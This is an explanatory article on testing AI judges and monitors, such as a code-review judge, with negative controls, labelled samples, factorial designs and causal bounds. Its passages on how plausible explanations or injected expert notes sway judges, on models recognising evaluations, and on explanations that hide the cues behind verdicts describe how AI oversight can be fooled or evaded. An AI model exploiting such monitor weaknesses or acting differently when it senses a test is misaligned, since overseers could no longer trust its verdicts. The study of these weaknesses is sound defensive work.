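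In symbols, with A for the current length, Z for the earlier length, Y for approval and W for the scan:

effect = δ(A,Y) − δ(A,W) × δ(Z,Y) / δ(Z,W)

Each δ is the regression coefficient that links the two variables in brackets. Simply subtracting the scan's 4 points from the 10 would assume that care has the same effect on approval as on the scan. The second control makes that assumption unnecessary, but the correction needs others:

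- **Completeness.** The controls must vary enough to capture the unmeasured cause. A pass-or-fail scan might represent an author who is either careful or careless, but it could not capture care and difficulty as two separate causes. The investigator would need a record of difficulty or further controls.
- **Positivity.** Every combination of the exposure and the control exposure must be possible. If authors who once wrote long explanations always do so, the regressions cannot separate the two lengths.
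- **The form of the model.** The simple formula assumes straight-line relationships, and that care affects approval equally whether the explanation is long or short. More general versions relax this.

The correction is also unstable when the controls are weakly related. If the link between the earlier explanation and the scan were 1 point instead of 2, the estimated bias would double to 12 points and the corrected effect would be −2. Bots and colleagues also cite a simulation in which correction with control exposures was unreliable when the records measured either exposure inaccurately.

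### When nobody checks the rejected outputs

The company's records often show whether an approved patch was correct, because someone used it. A rejected patch may be discarded without anyone learning whether it was correct. The company can then count wrong approvals but not wrong rejections, and analyzing only the approved patches can be misleading.

In the next invented record, explanation length is unrelated to patch quality, but the monitor approves 60% of wrong patches with long explanations and 20% of wrong patches with short ones. It approves 95% of all correct patches.

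| | Long explanation | Short explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All patches | 800 correct, 200 wrong | 800 correct, 200 wrong |
| Approved patches | 760 correct, 120 wrong | 760 correct, 40 wrong |
| Wrong share of approved patches | 13.6% | 5.0% |

Because of the monitor's bias, someone who saw only the approved patches might wrongly conclude that authors who write long explanations write worse code. The same problem can affect a negative-control outcome, so the security scan should cover every patch, not just the approved ones. Coston warns of a similar gap in the COMPAS data, which exclude defendants who stayed in jail and so had no opportunity to reoffend.

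The most direct solution is to check a random sample of rejected outputs. If the company checks one in ten, each checked patch represents ten rejected ones. In the example, the sample would contain on average 4 correct and 8 wrong patches with long explanations, and 4 correct and 16 wrong with short ones. Multiplying these counts by ten and adding the approved patches gives the original 800 correct and 200 wrong patches in each group.

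A company might prefer to check the outputs the monitor was least confident about. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) examines systems in which a person verifies only some of an AI model's labels. On four labelling tasks, the error rates generally stayed close to the chosen target. But outputs selected this way are not a random sample. To estimate the monitor's overall error rate, every output must have some chance of being selected, and the investigator must know that chance and weight each selected output accordingly.

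### What researchers have applied to AI judges

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied empirical calibration or paired negative controls to the recorded verdicts of an AI judge. Coston's test uses the same logic, but its published applications are to a law-school model and a criminal-risk score. In their survey of causal methods for language models, Frauen and colleagues name correction with human labels as the approach for AI judges. They describe adapting sensitivity analysis as a largely open problem. Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden bias would have to be to change a conclusion.

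Shin and Sala's own method comes closest. They edit features such as formatting and length, rescore the edited outputs with the same panel of judges, and reduce the influence of features that change the scores. It did better than every existing method they tested on 11 of 12 datasets. But it requires rerunning the judges, and they used labelled data to choose the edits and settings. *CARE* (2026) works from recorded scores and models hidden influences that the judges share, such as length and style. Without reruns, as Shin and Sala point out, it has to rely on assumptions about the structure of the scores, for example that a few hidden factors explain what the judges have in common.

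Most other corrections use a small set of trusted labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a set to correct estimates based on a judge's verdicts. Arawjo simulated judges whose scores depended on features such as length, which were related to quality in some cases but not in others. Tests corrected with human labels produced false positives at close to the intended 5% rate, while uncorrected tests could produce many more.

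Landesberg and Narayan (2025) cite negative controls as a model for their method in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, though it also depends on labels. They use one system's outputs to learn how a judge's scores relate to trusted labels. They then label a small sample from another system and check whether the error in predicting those labels from the scores averages zero. The check correctly flagged a system they had designed to be unhelpful. The trusted labels came from GPT-5 rather than people, so the experiment shows only agreement with a stronger model.

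Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate a new system from old records alone, by giving more weight to recorded responses that the new system would be likely to write. This method ranked pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. Generating new responses and scoring them with the calibrated judge raised the figure to 94%. Reweighting failed because the old records contained too few responses like those of the new systems.

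## How a control can mislead

Penning de Vries and Groenwold warn that negative controls can lack both specificity and sensitivity. A control with low specificity can fail a judge whose everyday verdicts are sound, and a company that trusts the result may replace a good judge. If the control has low sensitivity, a judge that approves work for spurious reasons can pass it, and the company may keep using that judge.

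### False alarms

| Cause of the false alarm | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The borrowed evidence supports the output | Approvals cluster on a few pairs, and the judge's reasons cite details that fit | Read a sample of the pairs by hand |
| The edit altered the correct verdict | Most changed verdicts come from one type of edit | Have people compare the two versions without knowing which one is the edit |
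| The fault appears only on odd inputs | Failures occur with one kind of input and no other | Count how often that input occurs in normal use |
| The judge's verdicts vary at random | Verdicts change about equally often in both directions | Rerun unchanged prompts |

**Borrowed evidence.** Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, 2023) tested whether models use both parts of an input by replacing one part with the corresponding part of a random item. They first read 50 swapped pairs from each dataset to check whether the correct answer had changed as intended. It had changed in all 50 pairs from each of six datasets, and in 92–98% of pairs from four others.

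SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which a model decides whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither, had to be dropped. The sentences in a swapped pair should be unrelated, but this was true of only 70% of pairs. SNLI's first sentences are image captions, and its annotators assumed where possible that "a man" or "a person" in both sentences referred to the same individual. A sentence about a man pointing at a chalkboard therefore contradicted one about a person walking over rough ground with a big bag.

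Patches to the same program can also overlap, so a log borrowed from one patch may support another. If 8% of borrowed logs did support their new patch, a perfect judge would approve 8% of the patches and fail a test with a 5% limit. Reading 50 pairs and finding no overlap would not quite rule out a rate above 5%, since the upper bound is still 5.8%.

**Edits that change the verdict.** *A Judge Should Know What Changed* shows that filtering out bad edits is not always enough. An automatic search removed most of the unintended claims from the lengthened sentences, but agreement among the three readers did not improve (0.60 before, 0.57 after). One reader still thought that 32 of 46 edits changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. The readers had not been told whether extra precision adds to a claim. The investigator has to set a rule for this or drop the edit.

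Differences in quality can also look like bias when the investigator compares different outputs instead of edited copies. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each repeatedly choose 20 story ideas from a shared list of 200, then score all the selections on a 7-point scale with no indication of which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's among the best. After the researchers adjusted for quality and for how harshly each judge scored, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the judges' average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points.

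**Odd inputs.** *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* reports that Llama-3.1-8B showed 80 false preferences on empty and blank pairs. These came from just two prompts, each repeated 40 times, so they are weaker evidence than false preferences on 80 different prompts would be. Elazar and colleagues avoid deleting part of an input because the result would be hard to interpret. If a model's answer stays the same after the deletion, the model may have been ignoring that part, or it may be behaving erratically on an input unlike any in its training.

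**Random variation** differs from judge to judge. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured how well judges agreed with themselves over three runs on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers. On the scale it used, 1 is perfect agreement and 0.8 is the usual standard. Llama 3.1 scored 0.27 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.51. Newer judges seem much steadier. Norman and colleagues, using the same benchmark but a different setup, report 0.93 for GPT-5.4, 0.96 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.98 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

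In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 trials. An investigator may need that many to draw conclusions about a single patch. Testing more patches is usually a better way to estimate an overall rate than repeating trials on each patch.

A consistent judge can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.98 for self-agreement on JudgeBench, another benchmark in Norman and colleagues' study, but its verdict changed on 37% of items when the two answers switched places.

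### False reassurance

| Cause of the false reassurance | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The control omits the real cause | The judge passes this control but fails one built differently | Build a control around each suspected cause |
| Opposing biases cancel out | Many verdicts change, but the average barely moves | Count changes in each direction, and look at groups of items separately |
| There are too few trials | The confidence interval includes effects large enough to matter | Use an equivalence test with a margin set in advance |
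| The judge treats an artificial input differently | Results get worse as the controls look more natural | Mix realistic controls in with normal work |

A control can mislead when it leaves out the cause of a bias. Chae and colleagues' blind test suggests that judges do not favour their own work. In a second experiment, they labelled each selection "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label, by about 0.4 points on average, and it made no difference whether the label was true. The blind test could not have revealed this because it left out the labels. A company would be wrongly reassured if it hid the author's name when testing a judge but showed it in production.

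The company could also hide the name in production, and then the blind result would apply. But the selections contained no text written by the models, so the experiment did not test whether a judge might favour its own work because of the writing style. It therefore cannot rule out self-preference on ordinary prose.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is the worse one. The judges agreed with the human labels 48.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Averaging over both orders of the answers to remove position bias lowered agreement to 45.6%. A judge that always picks the first answer is right about half the time, so position bias was pulling the results towards 50% and partly hiding a bias towards longer answers.

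A borrowed log's tidy appearance might win approval for some patches, while its mismatch with the code might make the judge harsher on others, as irrelevant sources did in Kumar's study. Suppose that, of 200 patches, the judge approves 30 only with the borrowed log and another 30 only with no log. The approval rate is the same in both conditions. But if rerunning the judge on unchanged inputs flips only about 5 verdicts in each direction, the log is changing many verdicts.

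Averages over judges or tasks can hide problems too. Before any adjustment, the ten judges in Chae and colleagues' blind test scored their own selections only 0.18 points higher on average, but individual gaps ranged from −0.90 to +1.09. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, one judge with a strict prompt passed the overall tests on 485 items, but it chose the better answer on 58 (38%) of the 154 items about following precise instructions.

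A control with too few trials can miss a bias. Running more trials narrows the interval around the control's result, but this may not be enough, because a small bias in the control can accompany a large one in the main comparison (Penning de Vries and Groenwold). For example, a judge that is less likely to approve a patch when the log doesn't match it might approve only 1% more patches with a borrowed log than with no log, but 15% more with an ordinary log, regardless of what it contains. A margin of 5 points in the control would then be too wide. The investigator should choose the margin by considering how much weaker the cause of the bias is likely to be in the control.

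A control that uses artificial inputs can mislead because a judge's verdict can depend on what its prompt says about the situation. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three judges whether the same responses were safe, with and without a sentence about what would happen to the model that wrote them. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of one set of borderline responses as unsafe without the sentence, and 23.3% when the prompt stated that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

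That was the largest effect on the two safety benchmarks, where the average shifts were only 2 to 4 points. Across 72 combinations of judge, condition, benchmark and type of response, the share of responses flagged fell in 46, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. The judges are also no longer recent models. Still, an investigator should not test a judge with a neutral prompt if the production prompt mentions consequences.

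Gupta and colleagues told the judges about the consequences, so their experiment does not show that a judge can recognise a test on its own. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) looks for signs of such recognition in models' written reasoning. It distinguishes noticing that a question looks like a test from inferring that someone intends to evaluate the model. An automatic classifier agreed with a human reader about the first in all 50 samples and about the second in 46.

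This method is harder to use on a judge, whose job is to evaluate. The study warns that routine reasoning about assessing an answer can resemble awareness of a test. The method also misses anything a judge leaves out of its reasoning. Gupta and colleagues found no mention of the consequences in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning across 4,560 judgments. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for labels in tests of six judges.

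Varying how natural the controls look is more informative. The investigator can also mix controls with normal items and ask a separate model to pick them out. If that model does no better than guessing, the judge probably can't spot them either.

### Shortcuts that need the whole input

A clean result from a test on part of the input is especially easy to misread. Researchers who build datasets often train a new model on only part of each item, which they call a partial-input baseline. On SNLI, a model that sees only the second sentence should be right about a third of the time. It can reach 70%, because the people who wrote those sentences tended to use certain words, such as "sleeping", in contradictions. A high score therefore means the data contains a shortcut.

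In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two datasets to show that a low score from a partial-input baseline can reveal very little. For the first dataset, they made three copies of each SNLI item, one for each label, and replaced the first sentence of each copy with its label. A model that sees only the second sentence gets three identical inputs with different answers, so it can only guess, while a model that sees both sentences can read off the answer.

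A model that sees only the first sentence would expose this trick, so in the second dataset each sentence starts with a code word, and the pair of code words determines the label.

| | Second sentence has B | Second sentence has D | Second sentence has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First sentence has A** | Supports | Neither | Contradicts |
| **First sentence has C** | Contradicts | Supports | Neither |
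| **First sentence has E** | Neither | Contradicts | Supports |

Each code word appears once with every label, so neither sentence alone helps predict the label. But the two sentences together always determine it, so a model can score 100% without understanding either one.

Feng and colleagues then looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. Their model was right 88.3% of the time with both sentences and 70.1% with only the second. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, which is equivalent to solving 15% of the items the model got wrong with the second sentence alone. For example, given only "The young boy is crying", the model wrongly labeled it as supported, but it correctly chose "contradicts" when also given "camera". Similar training items paired a child smiling at a camera with a sentence about crying. The noun may carry a little real information, since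 people do smile for cameras, but it is not a sound basis for a verdict.

The logic applies to any judge, even though the models are old. Suppose a code-review judge approves a patch whenever the test log mentions one of the patch's files. It will reject any patch without a log and any log without a patch. These results look reassuring, but the judge never checks whether the tests passed. Rejecting an incomplete input rules out only shortcuts that work on the remaining part, and this judge's shortcut needs both the patch and the log.

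This judge could also pass a test with borrowed logs, because a random log will rarely mention the right file. Elazar and colleagues note the same weakness in their own test, which a model can pass by checking whether the two parts share any words. The investigator could catch the judge with a log that names the patch's files but lists their tests as skipped.

Feng and colleagues still recommend partial-input tests as a sanity check, because each one rules out a particular kind of shortcut. A high score also needs careful interpretation. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took SNLI items that a simple or partial-input model had answered correctly and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct label changed. A model that relied only on the second sentence would have kept its old answer. A model trained on both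 sentences gave the new correct answer 76–90% of the time for five of the six kinds of change, and 42% of the time for the sixth. They conclude that success on part of the input is a warning sign but doesn't prove that a model ignores the rest.

Elazar and colleagues' results support this. Partial-input models did very well on the reading questions in SQuAD 2.0, but models given the whole input changed their answer after at least 97% of swaps. On MNLI, another set of sentence pairs, they did so after between 47% and 82% of swaps. The researchers could not have learned from the data alone which models used the whole input, so they had to test the models themselves.

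### Labels that reward surface features

A judge that relies on a shortcut can also look accurate because the labels used to validate it contain the same shortcut. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested this with simple predictors that used only features such as length, punctuation, formatting and character patterns. The predictors had to pick which of two responses was labeled better in the benchmark, so random guessing would score 50%.

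| Benchmark | Labels reproduced from surface features |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

The study describes this as 55–67% of the labels in five public sets, but the fifth set, HelpSteer2, has no comparable figure because it rates responses one at a time. Surface features predicted HelpSteer2's ratings only slightly better than chance.

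RewardBench limited the length of its preferred responses so that a judge could not succeed by picking the longer one. This reversed the bias instead of removing it, and picking the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time in the released set. LLMBar, which makes the worse answer look better, has a stronger version of the same problem. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that picking the shorter answer scores 79.9% on it.

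When labels correlate with length, a judge that looks only at length can score higher than one that reads the responses. For example, judge A might read both responses and be right 58% of the time, whichever is longer, while judge B ignores the content and always picks the shorter one. On RewardBench, B would score higher, at 59.7%. Splitting the results by whether the better response is shorter or longer would reveal the difference. A would score 58% in both groups, while B would score 100% when the better response is shorter and 0% when it is longer.

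A judge that does well on leaky labels may still be a good judge. Surface features alone cannot explain a score of 90% on these benchmarks. The patterns also seem largely specific to each benchmark, since predictors did much worse on a different set in the only two cases the researchers could test. A judge that never trained on a benchmark is therefore less likely to have learned its quirks. The votes in MT-Bench may also partly reflect a real human preference for longer answers, which the study could not separate from a flaw in the labels.

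Test sets can be built so that simple rules score close to 50%. RM-Bench, which came closest, presents each pair in three different styles. Bellibatlu and colleagues started with data in which people preferred the longer response about 70% of the time, and took equal numbers of pairs in which the longer and the shorter response had won. Picking the longer response then scored 50.8%. On a separate task about relevance, picking the response that shared more words with the query scored 54.0% (95% interval 47.8% to 60.0%), so word overlap may still slightly predict the correct answer. An investigator who takes positive controls from a public benchmark should first test whether simple rules like these can pass them.

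### Passed controls are easier to publish

When a paper reports passed controls, readers may not know how many failed ones the authors left out. Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023), in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, looked for signs of this in 377 papers from 11 journals. If every placebo test examines an effect that is truly zero, 5% should be significant at the 5% level by chance, half of them in the same direction as the paper's main result.

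| Significant placebo tests | Expected by chance | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction as the main result | 2.5% | 1.29% |
| Either direction | 5% | 3.10% |

About half of the expected placebo test failures in the more embarrassing direction were missing. The true shortfall is probably larger, because some of the studies must have had real biases that a placebo test would detect. At least 98.9% of the papers concluded that their placebo tests supported their methods.

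The gap amounts to about two tests in a hundred, so most of the published passes are probably genuine. Dreber and colleagues also had to judge which tests to count, although leaving out five doubtful papers strengthened the evidence. The researchers cannot tell whether authors hid the failures or journals rejected the papers that reported them.

Selective reporting can mislead much more when one team runs many versions of a control. Suppose a faulty judge has a 50% chance of failing each version and a sound judge has a 5% chance. Passing a single version multiplies the odds that the judge is sound by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. If the team tries five independent versions and reports only the best result, a faulty judge has a 97% chance of passing at least one, so the reported pass multiplies the odds by only 1.03.

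Dreber and colleagues suggest registering placebo tests in advance, but note that this is hard to enforce when researchers may already have seen the data. Enforcement is easier with an AI judge, because its verdicts don't exist until someone runs the test. The company can register the list of controls first and then publish every result.

### Tuning a judge on its own controls

The obvious way to fix a judge that fails a control is to train it on that control. Elazar and colleagues tried this with T5-large, a language model that changed its answer after only 71.5% of swaps on MNLI. They added swapped pairs, labelled as unrelated, to its training data. It then changed its answer after 99.7% of swaps, while its accuracy on ordinary items stayed at 89.3%.

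They present this as a way to make models more robust, and it may well be, since the model lost no accuracy. But the training and test pairs came from the same procedure, so the model may have learned to read the first sentence closely, or only to notice when two sentences are unrelated. The test is now less able to distinguish these possibilities than it was before the training. The method also worked less well for GPT-3, which received the swapped pairs as examples in its prompt. Its score on the swaps rose from 66.2% to 76.7%, but its accuracy on ordinary items fell from 77.4% to 66.4%.

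The code-review judge could likewise improve on its controls without getting better at reviewing patches. If the company adds "reject the patch if the log names different files" to the prompt, the judge may reject every borrowed log and still approve patches whose own logs contain a failed test. The company should therefore keep some controls out of all tuning, including at least one built by another method. For example, it could run the right tests on the program as it was before the patch and use that log, with the version number visible. The file names match, so the new instruction doesn't help, and the judge has to detect that the tests never ran on the new code.

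## What the results can and cannot identify

A company can answer only some of its questions with a negative control, even if the control is sound and was not used to tune the judge. Detecting that some spurious cause contributes to approvals does not show which cause it is, and neither detecting nor identifying the cause gives the judge's error rate. The table lists five separate questions.

| Question | What the investigator does | What has to be true |
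|---|---|---|
| Does some spurious cause act? (detection) | Runs a negative control and compares the approval rate with the tolerated one | The control leaves no legitimate ground for approval |
| Which cause is it? (attribution) | Varies the suspected cause by itself, and makes a harmless edit of similar size for comparison | The edit changes nothing else that affects the verdict |
| How many approvals persist without evidence? | Runs the same items with and without the evidence | Verdicts stay the same when nothing changes |
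| How many approved outputs are wrong? (error estimation) | Checks a random sample of approved outputs against correct labels | The labels are right |
| Does the result hold in deployment? | Tests the live configuration on items drawn from real use | Later items and settings resemble the tested ones |

In the trial with 200 faulty patches, the judge approved 60% of them when they came with a borrowed log, which answered the first question. The trial could not answer the fourth question because the investigator had chosen only faulty patches, so all 170 that the judge approved with their own logs were bound to be wrong.

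### Seeing both outcomes for one patch

A judge, unlike a patient, can go through both conditions, so we can track each approval individually. The judge approved 170 patches with their own logs and approved 110 of them again with a log from another patch, so 65% of its approvals persisted without the evidence.

This analysis assumes that the patch and the log fully determine each verdict. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) explains that an individual's outcome under a different treatment is a well-defined target only under that assumption. If the outcome is random, we can estimate only its probability.

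Some judges repeat their verdicts much more consistently than others. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on the same inputs at a temperature of zero. On a benchmark of chatbot answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. Gemini's changes were concentrated in a few close calls, where the rate was about 40%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* also found that GPT-4.1-mini changed 7.9% of its verdicts at a temperature of zero.

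Majority votes help with mild instability. If a judge approves a certain patch nine times in ten, two single reviews will disagree 18% of the time, but two majorities of three reviews only 5% of the time. Voting does not help if the judge approves the patch half the time, because there is no settled verdict to compare. In that case, the investigator should report the patch's approval rate with each log.

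Without reruns, persisting approvals are easy to misread. A judge that ignored the patches and approved at random, 85% of the time when shown a patch's own logs and 60% of the time when shown borrowed ones, would produce about 102 persisting approvals, close to the 110 in the trial. Rerunning the patches with their own logs would reveal the randomness, because the judge would change its verdict on about 51 of the 200.

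### Bounds from two approval rates

Sometimes an investigator knows only the two approval rates, 85% and 60%, because a report gives only totals or because the judge reviewed each patch once, with one log or the other. The rates do not determine how many patches the judge would approve with both logs, but they do limit the number.

Let a be the share of patches approved with their own logs, b the share approved with borrowed logs, and x the share approved both times. The overlap x cannot be larger than either a or b. The share approved at least once is a + b − x, which cannot be more than 1, so x must be at least a + b − 1. Together:

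max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ x ≤ min(a, b)

These are the Fréchet inequalities, which *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) uses to derive bounds for more complicated cases. Here they put x between 0.45 and 0.60. Dividing by a, which is 0.85, gives the share of approvals that persist, which is between 53% and 71%, or 90 to 120 of the 170 approvals in the trial. If both approval rates were 50%, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

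Testing more patches would make the two rates more precise, but neither that nor assigning the logs at random would close the gap between the bounds. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both did occur. Frequencies alone do not identify this probability, even without confounding. For the contents of a patch's own log, compared with a borrowed one, the probability of necessity is 60/170, or 35%. The two approval rates alone would place it only between 29% and 47%.

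If we assume that no patch would be approved with a borrowed log but rejected with its own, then all 120 approvals with borrowed logs are persisting ones, and the share of approvals that persist would be exactly 71%. In the trial, 10 patches were exceptions to this assumption, although they may be noise.

### When evidence and cue would each have been enough

The look of the code, rather than the suspected cue, may explain some of the 110 approvals that persisted.

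Other approvals may have been overdetermined, meaning that either of two causes was sufficient. With a patch's own log, the judge may have read the results and found them satisfactory. With the borrowed log, the tidy layout may have been enough. Approval with the borrowed log therefore does not show that the judge ignored the results in the patch's own log. If the results were sufficient, removing the tidy layout would not change the approvals given with the patches' own logs.

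The investigator can separate the two causes by varying them independently in a two-by-two factorial experiment. The test results belong either to the patch or to another patch, and the log has either a tidy layout or a raw one. The table gives invented results for the 200 patches.

| Patches approved | Tidy layout | Raw layout |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's own results | 170 (85%) | 150 (75%) |
| Another patch's results | 120 (60%) | 20 (10%) |

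The tidy layout adds 50 points when the results are irrelevant, but only 10 when they belong to the patch. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

(85 − 75) − (60 − 10) = −40 points

A negative interaction means that each cause adds less when the other is present, as we would expect if either one alone is often sufficient for approval. We can confirm that this was true for some patches with the Fréchet inequalities. The judge approved 150 patches when shown their own results in a raw layout and 120 when shown irrelevant results in a tidy one, so it must have approved at least 70 in both conditions. It approved at most 20 of those when neither cause was present. For at least 50 patches, then, either cause alone was sufficient, and the judge did not approve the patch when both were absent.

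A positive interaction means that the two causes, here the test results and the log's layout, reinforce each other. Suppose the judge approves 10% of patches with neither cause, 20% with either one alone and 80% with both. The interaction is (80 − 20) − (20 − 10) = +50 points. The judge may use test results only when they are easy to read. A control with a tidy borrowed log would show only 20% approval and would not measure most of the layout's influence.

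An interaction of zero is harder to interpret. If neither cause ever turns an approval into a rejection, the interaction equals the share of patches that need both causes for approval minus the share for which either is enough. Equal shares cancel out, so the investigator should look at each patch's four verdicts as well as the averages.

Experiments that change one factor at a time cannot identify interactions between factors. *BiAxisBias* (2026) notes this limitation in its main tests of bias in language models. To look for interactions, the researchers analysed all 24 combinations of four factors. Each additional yes-or-no factor doubles the number of combinations, so it makes sense to reserve this design for causes that seem likely to interact.

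### Narrowing down the cause

A factorial experiment attributes an effect to an edit, but the edit may have changed more than the investigator intended. For example, an edit that substitutes a raw log may make the text harder to read as well as less tidy.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. Without the second figure, a researcher might have blamed gender for changes that almost any rewording would cause. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing each edit with a harmless one that alters about the same amount of text.

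Even if changing the suspected factor alters answers about as often as paraphrasing does, the factor may still have an effect, because it may shift answers in one direction while paraphrases change them in no consistent direction. When Yang and colleagues tested for a consistent direction in a task about people's occupations, they found a clear gender bias.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, extended work on attribution to judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. They ran each judge three times on each item and took the majority verdict, then repeated this with a note falsely saying that a domain expert had reached the opposite conclusion. Up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts were overturned when the note was added, though some of these might have changed without it.

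To find out what made the note effective, the researchers changed one of its properties at a time and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to identify errors in an agent's work. A note asserting that an error was present influenced the judge far more than one asking it to check for the error. Confident wording and an expert source strengthened the effect. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as a placebo note of the same length, so most of the effect came from the claim rather than the presence of a note.

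On four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success did. The overall rate of changed verdicts therefore does not measure the rate of spurious approval.

Ruling out one cause of spurious approval does not rule out causes that weren't tested. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 judges to check answers to questions about images, keeping the answers the same and varying the accompanying explanations.

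| Explanation shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Borrowed from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |
| Plausible, written for this answer | 29.7% | 12.6% |

A plausible explanation for a wrong answer reduced rejections by 12.7 points, even though the judges could see the image throughout and so could have checked. Generic and borrowed explanations both made the judges stricter on average, so an investigator who had run only those two controls might have wrongly concluded that explanations cannot produce unearned approval.

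### Equal control results, different error rates

Two judges can do equally well on a negative control but make very different numbers of mistakes. Suppose each approves 10% of patches that come with a borrowed log of passing tests. In normal use, both review 900 correct patches whose tests passed and 100 wrong ones whose logs show a failure.

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with a borrowed log | 10% | 10% |
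| Correct patches approved | 880 of 900 | 880 of 900 |
| Wrong patches approved | 5 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Wrong share of approved patches | 0.6% | 6.4% |

Both judges usually notice when a log belongs to another patch, but the second overlooks failures in the patch's own log, an error the control did not test for.

In Cai and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini each rejected 62 of 96 wrong answers that came with a borrowed explanation. When the answers came with the answering model's own reasoning for them, GPT-5.4 rejected 26 and GPT-5.4 mini rejected 13.

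To estimate error rates, the investigator needs correct labels. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, combine a judge's verdicts on many outputs with human labels for a few. With H and F again standing for the shares of wrong and correct outputs that the judge rejects:

share rejected = F + (H − F) × share wrong

share wrong = (share rejected − F) / (H − F)

Suppose a judge rejects 20% of all outputs, including 10% of the correct ones (F). If it rejects 70% of the wrong ones (H), then 17% of all outputs are wrong, as are 6% of those it approves. If H is 40%, these figures are 33% and 25%. The judge's verdicts look the same in both cases, so H can be estimated only with labels that show which outputs are wrong. A small labelled set still leaves H uncertain. If the judge rejects seven of the ten wrong outputs in the set, the 95% interval for H runs from about 40% to 89%.

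Adding more judges does not remove the need for labels. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows that if two judges disagree about whether an output is correct, at least one is wrong, but we cannot tell which from the disagreement alone. Both may also be wrong when they agree.

Running the same judge repeatedly does not help with this either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined AI judges that scored essays. Nine needed only one run to meet the study's standard of consistency and three needed two, but each judge's scores had their own bias.

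Labels also show whether a cue makes a judge better or worse. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the expert note overturned 18% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and corrected 30% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a judge that got 80 of 100 verdicts right would lose about 14 correct verdicts and gain 6, while one that got 50 right would lose 9 and gain 15. The note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, so it was true whenever the judge had been wrong. Without labels, a company could count the changed verdicts but could not tell the corrections from the new mistakes.

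### What a judge's stated reasons add

A judge's explanations don't reliably show why it approved something. Judges can leave out a cue that changed the verdict, as *The Silent Judge* showed, and they can also mention one that made little difference.

Marioriyad and colleagues found that a judge's explanations can omit labels that affect its choices and mention labels that have little net effect. When they swapped the labels "1950" and "2025" on pairs of stories, the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story changed by 71 percentage points, yet its explanations never mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B mentioned the authors' supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of choices between factual answers, but swapping those labels changed its choices by a net 3 percentage points. Changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out, but the result shows no consistent preference.

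Models may also acknowledge some cues more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If judges behave similarly, their explanations will be least informative when the judges approve correct outputs for spurious reasons.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, treat the verdict and the explanation as separate things to test. Let X be the texts under review, C an irrelevant cue, r the verdict and e the explanation. The function φ measures some property of the explanation, such as how well its wording fits a label. A judge that the cue does not affect satisfies two conditions:

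Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

A cue can leave the probability of each verdict unchanged but still change the average value of a property measured in the explanations. For example, a judge might choose the same summary after a label changes but give reasons that suit the new label. Even if the cue changes neither, this does not prove that the reasons are true, because a judge could give the same inaccurate reason every time.

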